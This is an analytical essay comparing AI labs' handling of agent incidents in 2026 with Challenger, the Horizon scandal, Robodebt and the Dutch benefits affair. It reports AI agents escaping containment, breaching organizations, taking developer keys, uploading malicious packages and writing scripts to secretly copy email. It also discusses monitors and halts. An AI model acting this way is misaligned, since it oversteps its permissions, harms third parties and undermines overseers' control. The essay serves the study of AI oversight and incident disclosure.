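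It is uncertain how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November and had just listed its shares on the stock market. The shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges the company's record mixed, saying it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

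Anthropic is also testing a waiting period to slow its own research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference probably reflects how long he thinks a company can wait on its own. OpenAI similarly says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

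### How fast the bad news travelled

If structural secrecy is at work, incidents should come to light long after they happen, and some did. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of which took place three to four months before, in April, Anadolu Agency reported. An AI agent's access to a Medicare portal in June became public only in September. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed incidents on other US government websites that also dated from the summer. Condon describes agents that found developer keys for data held by the Department of Education, and others that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Neither case appeared to expose non-public information.

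The time between an incident and a press release combines several delays. The company has to notice the incident, the news has to reach someone with authority, and that person has to decide to publish it. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy concerns the second step. The public dates for the April breach at Anthropic are consistent with a delay at any of the three. If nobody at the company noticed the breach until a search of old records in July, it had a detection problem. If an engineer noticed it in April and the report went no further than a team leader, that would be structural secrecy. If executives knew in May and waited, that was a choice, which might have been a good one if the victims needed time to repair their systems.

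The middle step can be seen only in the Hugging Face incident, when leaders approved repairs without understanding what junior staff had already found. OpenAI did better by that standard in September. It halted its most capable models soon after one of them escaped, and it told the public within five days.

Long disclosure delays can be a sign of improvement. Since July, OpenAI has searched its past activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents, The Straits Times reports. Such searches find only old incidents, which can raise the average delay. Suppose a company used to disclose two incidents a year, each after 10 days, then searches its records and discloses eight more, each 100 days old. Its average delay rises from 10 days to 82, although it has become more open. A fairer measure would include only incidents that began after the new monitoring was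 in place, and would count the delay from when someone first saw the alert.

### Whether stopping counts against normalization

A company that stops work may still have normalized a risk. In Vaughan's theory, people accept a departure from the rules because it has done no visible harm, so visible harm removes their reason for accepting it. An organization that had normalized a risk should therefore stop after an accident, much as one that had never accepted the risk would.

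A halt after a serious breach may be only weak evidence that a company is learning. As an illustration, suppose a company that was learning would stop after such a breach 90% of the time, and one that had normalized the risk would stop 80% of the time. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, a halt would raise the probability that the company was learning from 50% to only about 53%. Stopping before any harm could be stronger evidence. If the learning company would do that 50% of the time and the other only 10% of the time, stopping early would raise the probability to about 83%.

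This makes the August pause weak evidence, because it followed an attack on a real company, although Astra's test results would have been a reason to slow down anyway. The September halt is somewhat stronger evidence, because the escape was limited and OpenAI contained it. A company that had come to see escapes as routine would have patched the error and carried on, as OpenAI did in early July. The decisions on GPT-6.1 Astra and on Anthropic's next model are the strongest evidence, because no known harm from either model forced them.

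However, none of these decisions was independent of the events of July. Lawmakers and researchers were pressing both companies to slow down, and both chief executives had publicly agreed that they should. A pause can then be good publicity as well as good practice. NASA was also cautious after its accidents. It stopped Apollo for twenty months after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, and *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* credits that halt with helping to make the moon landing possible. Nineteen years after the fire, NASA launched Challenger. After that accident it stopped flights again and redesigned the joint that had failed, but it went on to accept foam debris until Columbia was lost.

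Halts can also become routine. OpenAI said in September that it expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. That may be realistic, since nobody fully controls the technology. But if each escape led to a short stop, some patches and a restart, staff could come to see escapes as ordinary events with a known procedure. NASA's engineers came to see a damaged ring in a similar way, as a problem report to close before the next flight.

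The better test will come after a long quiet period, when the new rules start to seem burdensome. OpenAI's monitoring will still use about a fifth more computing, and its staff will still have to stop work whenever they can't explain an alarm within half an hour, though the alarms may all have been false. OpenAI would have good reason to cut back if a monitor that used less computing caught just as many planted attacks. But if it cut back because no agent had escaped for a year, it would be repeating the reasoning of NASA, which treated shuttle flights that survived O-ring damage as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

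## Where the comparison with Horizon breaks down

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models soon after one of them escaped in September 2026. The Post Office said Horizon had no fault that would justify stopping, and it continued to prosecute subpostmasters using the system's data for more than a decade after the first complaints.

### Denial and disclosure

AI developers often disclose faults that the Post Office would have denied. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. If the Post Office had been as open about Fujitsu's error logs, Lee Castleton could have used them as evidence in court.

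One reply is that disclosure can itself make a flaw seem acceptable. Documenting O-ring erosion helped lead NASA's engineers to accept flying with it. Similarly, someone who has read about hallucination in ten successive system cards may start to think of it as a specification, like a car's fuel consumption. The cards also tend to compare each model with the one before, not with a fixed limit. Barkett and colleagues add that talking about safety is part of some laboratories' commercial identity, so a company may benefit from being candid about a flaw in a product it keeps selling.

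This reply is plausible, but no experiment supports it. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same agent, showing only one group the agent's published error rates, and comparing how much access each group gave it. The figures might make people more careful. They also let customers choose a safer product, which no subpostmaster could do.

A stronger reply is that the disclosure is incomplete. DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, an opinion article by a former OpenAI safety employee, says that Anthropic and Meta did not notice their own agents' attacks until OpenAI's became public. It adds that OpenAI left out another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked. It also repeats an allegation, which OpenAI disputes, that the company pressed employees to limit their investigation of that incident. Outsiders found some of the incidents first. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run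 Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Reuters first reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki. Independent researchers discovered that agents had also uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident but called the agents' actions "benign".

OpenAI has since announced a regular system for disclosing incidents, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports. This should help, though a company can only disclose what it has noticed, and it still chooses what to leave out. Even partial candour is very different from the Post Office's denials in court. This is the difference that most weakens Horizon as a precedent for the developers. It weakens Challenger less as a precedent, because NASA had also recorded its flaw.

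### Who can leave

A subpostmaster who distrusted Horizon had few options. His contract made him liable for losses, resigning did not cancel a debt, and the Post Office could prosecute him as well as demand the money. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it or switch to a competitor's, and doesn't owe the developer money when the chatbot hallucinates.

But many of the people whom AI affects are not its users. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. When someone gives an agent access to their inbox, they also expose private messages from friends, who have no say in it. Job applicants have little choice either. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. More than 90% of employers with such software rely on it for the first cut. Not all of that software is AI, but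 employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening.

The Public Law Project argues that people cannot contest an automated decision if they don't know an algorithm had a role in it, and wants a legal duty to tell them. In this respect a rejected applicant may be worse off than a subpostmaster, who at least knew the accusation came from Horizon. But the applicant has much less to lose. The subpostmasters' ordeal also required an institution that treated a computer's output as proof and left the accused to disprove it. In the clearest parallels so far, governments did this without language models.

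### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Australia's Department of Human Services launched Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Her average would be A$500, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. If she couldn't show otherwise, the department would demand money back. It recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS.

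Some officials knew early on that averaging was a problem. LSJ reports that lawyers advised a second department, Social Services, in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, then misled Social Services by indicating that the scheme would not use averaging, which he intended to be central to it. In March 2015 ministers approved the scheme, as one of 51 social services proposals, from a document that didn't mention averaging. In 2017 Serena Wilson of Social Services misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who then concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued until after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it did not. The Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people, including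 Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

The two official inquiries into Robodebt emphasized different causes, as readers of the Horizon evidence do. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, as quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that there was serious maladministration, but quoted a judge's remark that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. It blamed Withnell's conduct partly on a rushed timetable, a superior's unreasonable pressure and his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. Those conditions resemble production pressure, but the deceit was misconduct rather than normalization of deviance.

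In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents advances towards childcare and checked their entitlement later. If a parent had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of her own contribution, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to inspect. One input was whether the applicant was Dutch, and the national data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful. In 2017 one of the tax authority's own lawyers advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. The highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's harsh reading of the law for years, until 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed these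 families, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

Robodebt is the closer match for Horizon, because in both a calculation created a debt and the accused had to disprove it. The Dutch affair is closer to how public bodies now use machine learning. Its model only selected people for inspection, and officials and judges caused the harm afterwards, so a more accurate model would not have protected a parent who had made a small mistake.

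We can't learn much from either affair about the companies that build AI models, because neither agency had a competitor and either could have dropped its method by changing a policy. One useful parallel is the Ombudsman's review of Robodebt, which depended on what the departments chose to hand over. METR similarly relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI when its own measurement of Sol failed. There is no evidence that OpenAI misled METR, but an outside reviewer in that position may not be able to tell whether it has been misled.

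The remedies are harder to apply to language models. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the algorithms. Publishing Robodebt's rule would have exposed its fault quickly, because dividing a year's income by 26 clearly misstates the fortnightly earnings of someone whose income is irregular. A language model has no such rule to publish. Its output depends on billions of numbers, and a claimant could not work out from them why the model had flagged her.

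### Errors without a complete fix

When Fujitsu's engineers found the cause of a bug in Horizon, they could correct it. AI developers can make hallucination and prompt injection less frequent, but nobody knows how to eliminate either from a useful general-purpose model. A developer that waited for a complete fix might never release anything. Tolerating some errors can therefore be reasonable for AI, though tolerating the Callendar Square fault was not.

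This difference matters less than it seems to, because an institution's response to an error can matter more than whether engineers can prevent it. The Post Office did not need perfect software to avoid the scandal. If it had treated an unexplained shortfall as unexplained, each false one would have led to an investigation and perhaps cost it some money. Subpostmasters were ruined because the Post Office's rule was to make them pay for shortfalls.

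*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader case for managing AI's errors as societies have managed those of other technologies. The essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It recommends controls that engineers already use elsewhere, such as circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, reversible actions, and "least privilege" (giving a program only the access its task requires). Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical of making a person approve every action. They predicted that the person would approve actions without checking them, or that a less safe product would win. Anthropic's later experiment, in which testers caught about one dangerous command in seven, supports the first prediction.

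Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to make AI safer, and regulation to fill the gaps. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most careful of four companies, also had the best safety outcomes, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They acknowledge that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. Some AI errors are easy to trace and others are hard. A judge can trace an invented case to the lawyer who cited it, but an applicant may never find out that a model wrongly rejected them.

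Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable, and that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. The attack on Hugging Face was a clear counterexample because it happened during a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they concede that they had paid too little attention to development and testing and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They still maintain that known methods would have prevented the attack, and they want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. This would reverse the Post Office's arrangement, in which the person using the system paid for its mistakes.

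Their concession about precautions matters because the shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and Horizon were all normal technologies in this sense. Calling AI normal gives good reason to think people can control its errors, but it doesn't show that a company under pressure will control them.

Someone also has to decide how much harm is tolerable. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a summary of research on agent reliability, uses "safety" to mean that harm stays bounded when an agent fails. A low error rate alone doesn't limit harm in this way. If an agent makes 10,000 purchases a day, gets 0.5% of them wrong and can spend at most £50 on each, its mistakes cost at most £2,500 a day. If a better model halves the error rate but its developer raises the spending limit to £500, the maximum rises to £12,500.

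Developers know the error rates best, but they earn money by selling more access. Customers know what they could lose but usually can't measure the error rates. Neither has much reason to protect third parties. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who don't depend on a developer for access or funding and who can publish their findings. They cite the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the aviation regulator and the industry. Liability would impose financial penalties after harm occurs, but only when the injured person can trace it. An outside limit on access before release therefore seems most useful where harm is hard to trace or impossible to undo.

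Developers can't leave this job to the models. On one benchmark in the reliability research, most models were no better than chance at telling their correct predictions from their incorrect ones, so a rule that an agent should ask for help when unsure would offer little protection. Fixes can also have side effects. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the agent wrote the email-copying scripts because of training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

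### Harms without a count of uses

A limit on the rate of harm is useless if nobody can calculate the rate. Michael Santoro, who advises a project that classifies AI incidents, calls this the denominator problem. The number of recorded harms means little without the denominator, which is the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. If harms double while use triples, the rate falls by a third. Better detection or more reporting could also double the count without any change in the systems.

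Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In medicine, the choice of denominator is much harder. Suppose a hospital links ten injuries to AI in a year. Its models produced a million outputs, doctors used them in 20,000 decisions, and 5,000 patient visits involved AI. The rate is then 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 2,000 decisions or 1 in 500 visits. Santoro points out that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible. Counting outputs focuses on the model, while counting decisions includes the doctor who acted on its output. He adds that even a well-measured rate doesn't show that AI caused the injuries, because that would require a comparison with patients treated without AI.

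Most of the public evidence about AI's flaws, including the database of invented court citations and the collection of users' complaints about deceptive agents, records failures without the total number of uses, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Horizon had the opposite problem. The Post Office had a reliable denominator for an error rate, because it knew how many branches it had and how often they submitted accounts, but it had no reliable numerator, because it recorded false shortfalls as carelessness or theft. AI developers are better placed to produce both figures for their agents, since they have records of how many tasks the agents attempt and can investigate a sample of failures. They would also need to break the rates down. Santoro wants this done for medical rates by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can look good while one group suffers most of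 the harm. An average across all Horizon branches would similarly have hidden the subpostmaster whose branch kept showing losses in 2013.

### One system or many models

The Post Office used the first version of Horizon for about a decade and defended it for longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, then Sol, and then Astra in September. Quick replacement makes it easier to admit mistakes, because a laboratory can acknowledge a fault in an older model while advertising the new one. Acknowledging a fault in Horizon would have cast doubt on convictions the Post Office had already won.

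On the other hand, flaws persist from one model to the next. Every frontier model so far has hallucinated, for example. A company that replaces its models every few months also has little time to learn how each one fails, and competition shortens that time further.

For developers, Challenger is the closer precedent, because NASA kept flying the shuttle with a known flaw while its engineers looked for a fix. Horizon is closer to the position of an employer or government office that relies on a model's output to judge people. The 737 MAX, as Barkett and colleagues describe it, is a better parallel than either for the competition between developers. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify an old aircraft because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new one and spared airlines costly simulator training. Passengers, like many people affected by AI, had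 no part in that choice.

All three precedents had more mature standards than AI has. NASA had well-developed procedures, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, but none of the frontier laboratories is much more than a decade old. Barkett and colleagues argue that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. If so, a laboratory could be unsafe without ever lowering a standard, because its first standard was too low. Under the four questions, that would count as immaturity rather than normalization, though it could do just as much harm.

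Past safety is also weaker evidence of future safety for AI than it was for Horizon. If one monthly account in 1,000 contained a false shortfall one year, a similar share probably would the next, unless Fujitsu changed the software or branches used it differently. An accurate count of these errors would therefore have been a good guide to the future. For AI agents, even an accurate count can go out of date quickly, because attackers, unlike bugs, learn from failed attempts, and users give the agents access to more accounts.

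This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance that nobody would trust a system with consequential decisions until it had "demonstrate[d] reliable performance in less critical contexts." That is sensible protection against plainly incompetent systems. But criminals have had little reason to attack an agent that has managed a calendar for a year without trouble, and they would have much more reason if it could also move money out of a bank account. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating successful releases as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of models. For an agent, that evidence would have to come from tests with the new permissions switched on, against attackers who have had time to study it.
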